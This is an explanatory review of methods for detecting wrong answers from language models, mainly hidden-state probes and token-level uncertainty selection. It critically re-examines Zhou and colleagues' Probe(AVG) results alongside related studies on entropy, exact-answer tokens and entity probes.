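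Liu and colleagues combined two scores to tell true passages from false ones. The external context score is the similarity between each generated token's final hidden state and the average of the vectors of the context tokens that receive the most attention. This averaging is also a form of pooling, but the tokens come from the context and are chosen by attention instead of uncertainty. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward networks change the model's prediction of the next token, which roughly indicates how much the model draws on what it learned in training. They rescaled this second score and subtracted it from the first.

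Averaged over four models, the result was higher with the correct passage than with the false one for 79.2% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models rated their own confidence from 0 to 100, the rating was higher with the correct passage only about 20% of the time. This comparison counts ties as failures, such as when a model answers "95" in both cases, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that the models were usually more confident with the false passage.

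Each comparison also involves two versions of a passage for the same question, while a real system would usually have just one and would need a threshold that works across questions. Because GPT-4o changed only the answer, the score might respond to a mismatch between the new answer and the surrounding text, which a false passage written from scratch might not have.

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, but only for questions without context. These classifiers used the hidden state of the first generated token and were right about 74% of the time on TriviaQA, averaged over the six models. Always predicting the more common label would have been right 63% of the time. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.77.

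Uncertainty measured inside the model worked better. Liu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states at every layer to get token probabilities for each layer. Classifiers trained on measures such as the entropy of these probabilities and the surprisal of the generated token had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, higher than the hidden-state classifiers on all six models. Some of this advantage may come from using random forests, which combine many decision trees and may be less suited than logistic regression to vectors with thousands of coordinates, such as hidden states.

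In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman and colleagues combined hidden-state features into an uncertainty score specifically for questions with context. They used a few labelled examples to extract features related to understanding the context and answering honestly. The score beat earlier methods by up to 13 points on the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score identifies the answers a system should withhold.

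## The main experiment: averaging the hidden states of selected tokens

Zhou and colleagues tested their probe without added context, a setting where they thought uncertainty might still help predict which answers are wrong. They compared seven detectors. Three need no labelled examples, and the other four are probes that differ in which tokens' hidden states they use.

The language models were Fanar1-9b, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B, as in the context experiment. Each answered questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a dataset that the conference paper calls "Math" but does not describe further, giving nine combinations of model and dataset. As before, the models were prompted for concise answers to match the short reference answers.

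### Building the probe

To rebuild the probe, one records the logits at every step while the model answers, along with each token's hidden state at each of the last 20 layers. One then computes each token's EU from its largest logits and sorts the tokens by EU. Finally, one averages the hidden states of a chosen subset of tokens at one layer and fits a logistic regression to this average, using the same 70/30 split of the labelled responses.

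Zhou and colleagues show the results as heat maps, with a row for each layer and a column for each choice of tokens. Ten columns each use a single token: the five with the lowest EU, labelled EU 1 to EU 5, and the five with the highest, labelled EU −1 to EU −5. The other five columns use hidden states averaged over several tokens.

| Label in the heat maps | Tokens in the average |
|---|---|
| EU AVG (1,5) | The five with the lowest EU |
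| EU AVG (−1,−5) | The five with the highest EU |
| EU AVG (1,5) and (−1,−5) | Both groups |
| EU AVG (1,5) + EOS | The five with the lowest EU, and the final token |
| EU AVG (−1,−5) + EOS | The five with the highest EU, and the final token |

With 15 choices of tokens and 20 layers, each heat map shows 300 probes.

The conference paper leaves open some details needed to rebuild the probe. Adding EOS to five other tokens presumably gives each of the six a weight of 1/6, but one could also average the five first and then give EOS half the total weight. The paper defines "EOS" as the final generated token, which could mean either the last token of the visible text or the end-of-sequence token itself, whose hidden state takes one extra step to compute.

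The conference paper also doesn't give the number of responses, the number of logits that go into EU, or the rule for responses with fewer than five tokens. It doesn't mention regularisation either, a penalty on large weights that makes a classifier less likely to memorise its training set. The paper links to code and data, which may include these details.

### The rival detectors

The simplest baseline is LogProb, the average log-probability of the generated tokens. A response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a LogProb of −0.34. LogProb is the average surprisal with the sign reversed, so it is also a form of mean pooling, but over one number per token instead of a hidden state. P(True) involves showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true or false.

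For LogTokU, Zhou and colleagues averaged −AU · EU, instead of the reciprocal, over the ten least reliable tokens. If a response has ten tokens or fewer, this is the average over all of them. Ma and colleagues had found that LogTokU was barely better than entropy when it used every token, so the concise prompt may have weakened this baseline.

The four probes are all logistic regressions:

- **Probe(EOS)** uses the hidden state of the final token.
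- **Probe(Exact)** uses the exact-answer tokens and averages them if there are several. GPT-4o picked out at most three, with the reference answer in its prompt, which a detector in real use wouldn't have.
- **Probe(EU)** uses the single token with either the highest or the lowest EU.
- **Probe(AVG)** uses an average over a subset of tokens. The candidates include subsets chosen by EU, but also fixed positions such as the first and last tokens.

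Probe(AVG) is the method Zhou and colleagues propose. One practical advantage is that it doesn't need a second model to find the answer within the response. The logits needed for EU are already available once the model has generated the text. But Probe(EOS) doesn't need a second model either, and it doesn't need EU.

### The results

The table gives the AUROC for each detector, with the best result in each row in bold. The last row is the plain average of the nine rows above it.

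| Model and dataset | LogProb | P(True) | LogTokU | Probe (Exact) | Probe (EOS) | Probe (EU) | Probe (AVG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.709 | **0.734** |
| Fanar, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.672 | 0.683 | **0.783** | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.765 |
| Fanar, Math | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.827 | 0.790 | 0.794 | **0.833** |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.642 | 0.758 | **0.794** | 0.759 | 0.761 |
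| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.773 | 0.781 | **0.812** | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| Qwen, Math | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.565 | 0.627 | **0.703** | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.598 | **0.790** | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.733 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.751 | **0.818** |
| Gemma, Math | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.791 | 0.773 | **0.834** | 0.669 | 0.786 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.642 | 0.674 | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.724 | 0.768 |

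Zhou and colleagues conclude that Probe(AVG) performs best overall, followed by Probe(EOS) and Probe(EU). The averages don't support this ranking. Probe(AVG) and Probe(EOS) both average 0.768, and Probe(Exact), which they leave out, scores well above Probe(EU). Probe(AVG) beats Probe(EOS) in five of the nine rows and loses in four. It has the best result in three rows, while Probe(EOS) has the best result in four.

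The case for Probe(AVG) is stronger if you care about consistency. Probe(AVG) ranks first or second in seven rows, compared with five for Probe(EOS), which does poorly on Fanar. It also beats Probe(Exact) in eight rows, though by only 0.015 on average.

Whether averaging helps seems to depend on the model. Compared with Probe(EOS), Probe(AVG) gains 0.032 on average for Fanar but loses 0.021 for Qwen and 0.012 for Gemma. The two probes score almost the same on each of the three datasets: 0.743 for both on TruthfulQA, 0.790 against 0.787 on TriviaQA, and 0.773 against 0.776 on Math. Fanar may gain from the other tokens because its final token summarizes the response less well than the other models' final tokens do, but with only three models this is a guess.

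Comparing Probe(EU) with Probe(EOS) is a cleaner test of selection by uncertainty, because each uses a single hidden state without averaging. Probe(EU) does slightly better for Fanar, by 0.003 to 0.012, but worse for the other two models on every dataset, by 0.035 to 0.165. So if only one token is kept, the last is usually a better choice than the one with the most extreme EU. This is evidence against the idea that EU finds the most informative token, although several tokens chosen by EU could still be useful together.

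### Comparison with untrained scores

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that probes clearly outperform LogProb and P(True). The results support this conclusion better. Probe(AVG) beats P(True) in every row and LogProb in every row but one. The exception is Fanar on TriviaQA, where LogProb scores 0.774 and Probe(AVG) scores 0.765.

The size of the advantage varies a lot between datasets, though. On TriviaQA, LogProb averages 0.785 over the three models, only 0.005 less than Probe(AVG), and it needs no labelled answers. The gap is 0.081 on Math and 0.165 on TruthfulQA. This is probably because the datasets produce different kinds of errors. When a model doesn't know the answer to a trivia question, it often has to guess, and the guess gets a low probability. But a model may have seen the misconceptions in TruthfulQA many times in training and repeat them with high probability. Hidden states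 seem to be most useful for errors like these, which are hard to detect from probabilities alone.

The probes were also trained on labelled answers from the same dataset they were tested on. A company that wants to check answers to its customers' questions might not have any labelled answers, and the table doesn't show how well a probe trained on TriviaQA would work on Math. LogProb doesn't need labelled answers for training, though its threshold might still need adjusting.

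LogTokU's score of 0.790 for Gemma on TruthfulQA is strange. It is the best in that row, but LogTokU scores only 0.541 and 0.642 for the other two models on the same questions, and its 0.611 for Gemma on TriviaQA is the worst in that row. Without the 0.790, its average falls from 0.674 over nine rows to 0.659 over eight. Zhou and colleagues mention the TruthfulQA result as an exception but don't explain it. I would treat it as a fluke or an error until someone reproduces it.

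### The best of several subsets

According to the appendix, Zhou and colleagues evaluated every subset and reported the best one as Probe(AVG). They describe training and test sets but no validation set for choosing among the subsets, so they apparently chose the subset using the same test scores that the table reports. The best subset could also differ from row to row, in which case Probe(AVG) isn't a single method.

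Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose five subsets all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and the limited size of the test set adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the five will then score about 0.773 on average. The actual errors are not independent, because the subsets share tokens and are tested on the same responses, so the inflation would be smaller. But the advantage over Probe(Exact) is only 0.015, there is no advantage over Probe(EOS), and neither probe's score was selected from several subsets.

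An error of 0.02 is realistic for a test set of a few hundred responses. Using a standard approximation, and assuming half the responses are correct, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.027 with 300 responses and about 0.009 with 3,000. The conference paper reports neither the test set size nor error bars, and Probe(AVG) and Probe(EOS) differ by less than 0.03 in six of the nine rows. Comparing two probes on the same responses cancels some of the error, so these differences may be more reliable than the standard error suggests, but we can't tell from the table.

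The best subset may not have involved uncertainty, since the candidates included fixed positions such as the first and last tokens. There is weak evidence for this in the TriviaQA heat maps, which leave out the fixed positions. Their colour scales have no label above 0.76, but the table gives Probe(AVG) an AUROC of 0.818 for Gemma on that dataset. The 0.818 may come from a subset that isn't in the heat map, or from a separate run.

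The choice of layer raises the same problem. The conference paper doesn't say which layer each result in the table comes from. Zhou and colleagues do note that the best probes usually lie in the middle layers, not the last one, and that they "lack a principled way to select the best layer". If they chose the layer by its test score, all four probes had an advantage over LogProb, P(True) and LogTokU, which involve no choice of layer. Probe(AVG) would have benefited most, because its score could come from any combination of subset and layer.

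It's also unclear what "middle" means here, because the heat maps number the last 20 layers from 0 to 19 whatever the depth of the model. Those layers begin at layer 9 in a 28-layer model but at layer 29 in a 48-layer model, which is already past the middle. Someone applying the probe to a new model would have to search for a good layer again.

The usual remedy for both problems is to choose the subset and the layer on a separate validation set, then use the test set once. If labelled responses are scarce, one can choose them by cross-validation instead, repeatedly holding out a different part of the training data.

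### Low or high uncertainty

According to Zhou and colleagues, the subset "EU AVG (1-5) + EOS" reaches the highest AUROCs in the heat maps. In the caption, they define EU 1 to EU 5 as the tokens with the *smallest* EU. By that definition, the best average would consist of the final token and the five tokens the model had the most evidence for. But in the introduction and the conclusion, they credit high-uncertainty tokens.

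If the caption is right, the paper's conclusion reverses the result. The labels fit the caption if the code sorts tokens in ascending order of EU. Most code of this kind is written in Python, where −1 refers to the last item in a list, so −1 to −5 would be the five most uncertain tokens. If the code sorts them in descending order, EU 1 is the most uncertain token and the conclusion is right. The context experiment slightly favours the caption, because the lowest EU values were the most indicative there too.

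This matters because the intuition behind the method is that errors start where the model is uncertain. If the most certain tokens work best, EU might still be a useful way to choose tokens, but for a different reason. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Hamlet* and gives the wrong answer, "The author was Christopher Marlowe." These EU values are made up:

| Token | EU | Among the five lowest | Among the five highest |
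|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.040 | Yes | Yes |
| author | 0.035 | Yes | Yes |
| was | 0.030 | Yes | No |
| Christopher | 0.060 | No | Yes |
| Mar | 0.055 | No | Yes |
| lowe | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| . | 0.045 | Yes | Yes |

The model commits to the wrong author at "Christopher", where EU is highest. By the time it gets to "lowe", there is hardly any other way to continue, so EU is low even though the name is wrong. But the hidden state of "lowe" is the first that can reflect the whole name, so it might contain more information about whether the name is right. This is one possible explanation, and Zhou and colleagues don't test it.

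### When five tokens are most of the answer

In this example, the five lowest and the five highest tokens have three tokens in common, so the two pooled vectors differ only because one includes "was" and "lowe" and the other includes "Christopher" and "Mar". In general, if a response has T tokens and T is between five and ten, the two subsets share 10 − T tokens. In a five-token response, both subsets contain every token, so both pooled vectors equal the plain mean. The combined subset of the five lowest and the five highest includes every token of any response of up to ten tokens.

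The conference paper doesn't report how long the responses were, but the prompt asked for answers as concise as possible. A concise answer to a trivia question is often a name, a place or a date, which might take two to six tokens. Many of the responses may have been too short for the choice of tokens to matter much. Short responses would also explain how the paper could mix up high and low uncertainty without the results looking wrong, since the two subsets would perform about the same.

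The same goes for the single-token columns. In a five-token response, EU 1 and EU −5 are the same token, as are EU 2 and EU −4.

The final token, EOS, also matters more in short responses, because it makes up a sizeable share of the average when the subset includes it. The results for Qwen on Math fit this. Probe(Exact) scores 0.627 and Probe(EU) 0.646, while Probe(EOS) scores 0.703 and Probe(AVG) 0.699. If the winning subset included EOS, most of Probe(AVG)'s gain over Probe(Exact) and Probe(EU) may have come from EOS. For Qwen, averaging other tokens with EOS didn't help on any of the three datasets.

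A fair test of selection would need responses long enough for most tokens to be left out. In a 40-token response, the five tokens with the lowest EU and the five with the highest don't overlap, and each set covers an eighth of the response. Zhou and colleagues call open-ended generation an open challenge for their method, but it would also be the best setting for testing whether choosing tokens by EU works at all.

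### The missing averages

The table has no results for averaging over all tokens or over five tokens chosen at random. This is the most serious gap, because without these two controls we can't tell whether Probe(AVG) benefits from its choice of tokens or just from averaging.

Probe(AVG) beats Probe(EU) in all nine rows, by 0.044 on average. But averaging several tokens should help even if they are chosen at random. Suppose each token's score, β·h + b, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the mean is 1 higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. A probe that uses one token then has an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging five tokens cancels some of the noise, raising the AUROC to 0.79 if the noise is independent across tokens. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, which is probably closer to the truth for tokens in the same response, the AUROC rises to 0.68.

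That last gain is about 0.04, close to the difference between Probe(EU) and Probe(AVG), and it involves no token selection. The advantage of averages over single tokens, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise, therefore isn't evidence for choosing tokens by uncertainty. EU may still contribute something, since the numbers in the example are arbitrary.

Random selection would be the right control for the number of tokens. For example, if the best subset is the five tokens with the lowest EU plus EOS, it should be compared with five random tokens plus EOS, at a layer chosen the same way. If the random tokens do just as well, EU is unnecessary. If they do worse, the tokens selected by EU are more informative than average, but the mean over all tokens could still do as well because it averages away more noise. Selecting tokens by EU is worth the extra effort only if it beats both random selection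 and the mean over all tokens.

The heat maps already include one comparison with the number of tokens held fixed, between the five tokens with the lowest EU and the five with the highest. Zhou and colleagues show it only as colours and don't discuss it. Reporting the AUROCs for these two columns would show whether the ranking by EU matters, at least for responses of more than ten tokens. The other controls would also take little work, since they need no new answers from the language models, just the hidden states of all the tokens and a few more logistic regressions.

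## Whether uncertain tokens mark the place of an error

Choosing tokens by uncertainty assumes that a model is more uncertain where it makes an error. Zhou and colleagues' probes can't test this assumption, because the labels cover whole responses and don't locate the error. A direct test would check whether the model was more uncertain at words someone has marked as false than at other words.

### The first token of a false span

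Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, ran this test on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to tasks based on a source text, such as summarising it. Human annotators had marked every span of consecutive tokens that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The study needed the logits of every token, so it used only the responses of four open models, three versions of LLaMA-2 and one of Mistral-7B. Each model's responses contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

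Snel and Oh grouped the false tokens by their position within the span and compared each group with the tokens outside the false spans. The AUROC here measures how well entropy separates false tokens from supported ones, instead of wrong responses from right ones. It was close to 0.8 on all four models for the first token of a span, but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Other scores, including the raw logit of the generated token, did no better on the later tokens. They didn't test EU, but it also comes from the logits and may well have the same problem.

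Later tokens are hard to detect because the model has already committed to the error, as with the second half of "Marlowe" in the *Hamlet* example. If Y₁ is the first token of an answer and Y₂ is the rest, the chain rule for entropy gives

H(Y₁, Y₂) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁)

If a model is split evenly between Christopher Marlowe and Thomas Kyd, the first term is 0.69 and the second is close to zero, because the first name determines the surname.

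*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) measured how often false words follow one another in the same corpus. The probability that a word was false was 0.006 after a supported word and 0.902 after a false one. Itkin also trained detectors on 33 features per word, all computed from the text and outside models. Two of the detectors scored each word separately: logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.730, and a larger network reached 0.765. A recurrent network of similar size to the larger network read the whole sequence and reached 0.840. About two thirds of the improvement over logistic regression therefore came from using the surrounding words, which can help identify a false word that doesn't stand out by itself.

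Even for the first token, an AUROC of 0.8 is modest for picking out a handful of tokens. On average, 20% of the supported tokens have higher entropy than a first false token. In a response with 150 supported tokens, about 30 would rank above it, so a selector that takes the top five could easily miss it. Snel and Oh also found that the AUROC varied widely between responses.

Some of the 0.8 may also come from where false spans begin, since many probably start with a name, a number or a new phrase, which are hard to predict even when true. The comparison in *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) has the same weakness. In models that reason about images, entropy rose by 0.245 on average at the first false token and then fell sharply, while at a random point in correct responses it rose by only 0.012. But a random point is often in the middle of a word or a set phrase, where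 the next token is easy to predict. Comparing the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of true ones would be fairer.

### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, came close to this comparison by using questions with short factual answers. They skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. They then took its K = 100 most probable candidates, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the entropy H. First-token confidence is

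φ = 1 − H / log K

φ is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If two candidates each have half the probability, φ is still 0.85, so φ can be high even when the probability is split evenly between two answers.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question, used a second model to group the answers by meaning, and measured how many agreed with the original. They also measured agreement in exact wording and asked the models to rate their own confidence. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the answer was correct, averaged over the three models:

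| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The advantage over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. Combining them raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021. For short answers, the first token already provides most of the information that ten extra samples would.

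This doesn't show that using one token is better than using all of them, because Gabriel and Wang didn't test the average log-probability of the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues tested that average on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.774 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Gabriel and Wang got 0.772 with first-token confidence for a model of the same name and size. This is only a rough comparison, because the prompts and judges differed. First-token confidence also uses a token picked by its position, which may not be the most uncertain one.

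If a model's probability is split between Christopher Marlowe and Christopher Wren, the first token is certain and the uncertainty appears at the surname. But if the model gives a wrong answer high probability, the chain rule implies that each token in it also has high probability, so the method should fail because there is little uncertainty to detect. False context can make such confident errors more common. Gabriel and Wang don't expect their score to catch these errors, and they limit their claims to short answers given without documents.

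### High-entropy tokens in reasoning

Reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens before they answer, and they could go wrong at many points along the way. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

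The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect or open statements, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest average entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because choosing a different token there can lead the reasoning down another path.

To test this, they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Lowering it at tokens with entropy above 0.672 reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the other tokens. But this comparison favours the forking tokens, since a lower temperature hardly changes a token that is already almost certain. Their training results are stronger evidence. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and updated it only on the 20% of tokens with the highest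 entropy, it scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than when they updated it on every token.

However, a token can be useful for training without indicating whether a particular solution is wrong. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes high-entropy tokens at possible decision points in both correct and incorrect solutions, and notes that some low-entropy tokens are confident falsehoods. If these decision points are equally common in correct solutions, finding one does little to help predict whether the model chose wrongly there.

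### Planning tokens and choices of wording

Many high-entropy tokens may not be decision points. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning tokens by their function instead of their entropy. They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Any token in one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", counted as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that 30% were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected variations in phrasing or calculation.

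The share is low partly because planning tokens are rare. If they make up 4% of all tokens and 60% of them are in the top 30% by entropy, they account for 8% of the high-entropy tokens (0.04 × 0.6 / 0.3). That is twice their share of the text, so entropy helps to find them, but a selector would still pick more than ten other tokens for each planning token. Finding planning tokens also wouldn't be enough to find every error, because arithmetic slips occur outside the planning.

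Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) object in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that entropy can be high when the candidate tokens mean nearly the same thing. Their example is a model choosing between "company" and "company's". If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, which exceeds the threshold of 0.672 for a forking token.

They propose testing whether a token is a real fork by replacing it and checking whether the final answer changes. Their method picks the five tokens with the highest entropy in a response, replaces each with three alternatives in turn, and lets the model finish the response ten times from each alternative. A token is a real fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the ten continuations reach a different final answer. This takes 150 continuations per response, far too many for a detector meant to use little compute. Since the method tests only the five most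 uncertain tokens, it can rule out those that don't affect the answer but can't find a decisive token that the model generated with confidence.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes the random control missing from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, though for a different task. It shortened the reasoning of six models by keeping only some sentences, then made each model answer from what was left. On both AIME 2025 problems and logic puzzles, all six models did worse with the highest-entropy sentences than with random ones, although some differences were tiny.

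With individual tokens, by contrast, keeping those with the lowest entropy beat random selection on mathematics problems. The advantage came from numbers, which tend to have low entropy because there are few digits to choose from. The experiment measured which tokens a model needs to reach its answer, not which ones reveal an error, but it suggests that selecting high-entropy tokens would often leave out the numbers, including the wrong ones.

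### A confident false date

Suppose someone asks a model who finished the Eiffel Tower and when, and it answers "Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1887." The builders started in 1887 and finished in 1889. The table treats each word, and the year, as a single token and lists made-up probabilities for the candidate tokens.

| Token | Candidates and probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | Eiffel 0.5, Gustave 0.3, The 0.2 | 1.03 |
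| 's | 's 0.9, and 0.1 | 0.33 |
| company | company 0.5, firm 0.5 | 0.69 |
| finished | finished 0.6, completed 0.4 | 0.67 |
| the | the 0.95, it 0.05 | 0.20 |
| tower | tower 0.98, structure 0.02 | 0.10 |
| in | in 0.96, on 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 1887 | 1887 0.97, 1889 0.03 | 0.13 |
| . | full stop 0.8, comma 0.2 | 0.50 |

The three tokens with the highest entropy are "Eiffel", "company" and "finished", which are all harmless choices of wording. The false date, "1887", ranks eighth out of nine. Weighting tokens by surprisal wouldn't help either, because the surprisal of "1887" is only 0.03.

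The three selected tokens also come before the date, so the pooled vector would be the same if the model had written "1889". Mean pooling includes the date with a weight of 1/9, and last-token pooling uses the full stop, whose hidden state can contain information about the date through attention.

If the model had instead given 1887 and 1889 a probability of 0.5 each, the date would have had an entropy of 0.69 and replaced "finished" in the top three. So a selector based on entropy can find an error when the model splits its probability between a right and a wrong continuation, usually at the first token where the two differ. It will also select harmless choices of wording, which entropy alone can't distinguish from errors. It is unlikely to find the remaining tokens of a false name, or a falsehood to which the model gave high probability.

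### Uncertainty at a token and information in its hidden state

A token's hidden state can contain signs of an error even when the token's entropy is low, because the hidden state may reflect what the model has learned about the subject.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) looked for such signs in three models' answers to FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Wang had the models answer each question eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Among these confident answers, a probe on the mean of all the response's hidden states detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best score based on output probabilities.

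Not all of this reflects what the models had learned. A probe on a copy of one model with random, untrained weights had an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot test that included unconfident answers, presumably because it picked up surface features of the text. The trained probes' AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when they were tested on a different set of financial questions.

The information in hidden states also overlaps with what an outside observer can see. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the prompt, the response text, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples into one detector, then added hidden states. This raised the detector's AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, but by only 0.004 when the models had to name entries in security catalogues. The second task left little room for improvement, because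 the name alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.98 on one of the two models.

In the FinQA experiment, a probe on the last token of the *prompt* kept most of the advantage over output probabilities on confident answers. Hidden states can therefore help predict an error before the model has generated any of its answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, a probe on "Eiffel", "company" and "finished" might correctly flag the answer because the model has little information about the subject, although none of the three tokens is wrong. Top-k pooling could therefore have a high AUROC without selecting the tokens that contain the error.

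## Choosing tokens by position or meaning instead

A token's uncertainty only indirectly indicates where a response states its answer. Other researchers choose tokens more directly, by their meaning or position in the response.

### Exact-answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the exact-answer tokens. They define these as the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford".

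They tested four models on ten datasets, from trivia and arithmetic to film reviews, and let the models write freely. Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of one token, at the layer that did best on validation data. The AUROC was high just after the question, fell as the model generated more text, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, though less, towards the end. The last answer token worked better than the first, which fits the explanation for "lowe" in the *Hamlet* example.

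These are the AUROCs of six detectors for three of the models, averaged over the ten datasets:

| Detector | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability, whole response | 0.637 | 0.596 | 0.590 |
| Lowest token probability, whole response | 0.674 | 0.570 | 0.613 |
| Lowest token probability, exact answer only | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.688 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.705 |
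| Probe, last token of the response | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.742 |
| Probe, last token of the exact answer | 0.830 | 0.870 | 0.838 |

The token with the lowest probability has the highest surprisal, so the second row is a form of top-1 selection by uncertainty that uses the token's probability instead of its hidden state. It beats the plain mean on two models and loses on the third. Restricting the search to the exact answer improves the result on all three, by up to 0.106. The most uncertain token in a response therefore seems to lie outside the answer fairly often, where it may be a harmless choice of wording.

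Probes score 0.085 to 0.102 higher when they use the last token of the answer instead of the last token of the response. Zhou and colleagues found no such advantage, but they had asked for concise answers, which leave little text between the answer and the end of the response.

The drawback is that the answer has to be found first. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct up to five times to copy out the answer the response gave, and dropped the question if this failed. They therefore located most correct answers by matching and most wrong ones with a model. If the two methods mark the end of an answer slightly differently, a probe could learn that difference instead of learning to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

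Without a reference answer, a detector can prompt a model to find the answer in the response. This seems to work. On 1,000 TriviaQA responses per model, the four models extracted the exact answer from their own output 95% to 99% of the time. The extraction requires at least one more model call per response.

### Entity tokens in long text

A biography or a legal summary makes dozens of claims, so it has no single exact answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false entities, such as invented names, dates and citations, wherever they occur.

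To get the labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet mark the entities in each response, search the web for evidence and label each entity as supported or not. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers tested the procedure on passages with 904 planted errors, it caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

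The probe computes pᵢ = σ(β·hᵢ + b), the probability that token i belongs to a false entity. Often only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may lie entirely in the final "02". The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · token loss + ω · span loss

The token loss compares every token's probability with the label, while the span loss uses only the highest probability within each entity. Suppose the four tokens of a false entity have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weight on each token, the token loss is 6.3, but the span loss is only 0.1 because it uses just the 0.9. Training gradually raises ω from 0 to 1. By the end, the probe can concentrate on the most informative token in each entity without needing an uncertainty score to find it.

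Obeso and colleagues compared this probe with token entropy and with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled continuations vary. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1 8B and LLaMA-3.3 70B.

| Test set | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
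| | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| | 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

Token entropy does well on short answers and beats the probe on the smaller model. It does much worse in long text, probably because true names can also have high entropy, as in the US president example. On the three question-answering sets, entropy and the probe score the same entities, so the comparison shows that hidden states are more informative than entropy at those tokens. It does not show that entropy selects the wrong tokens.

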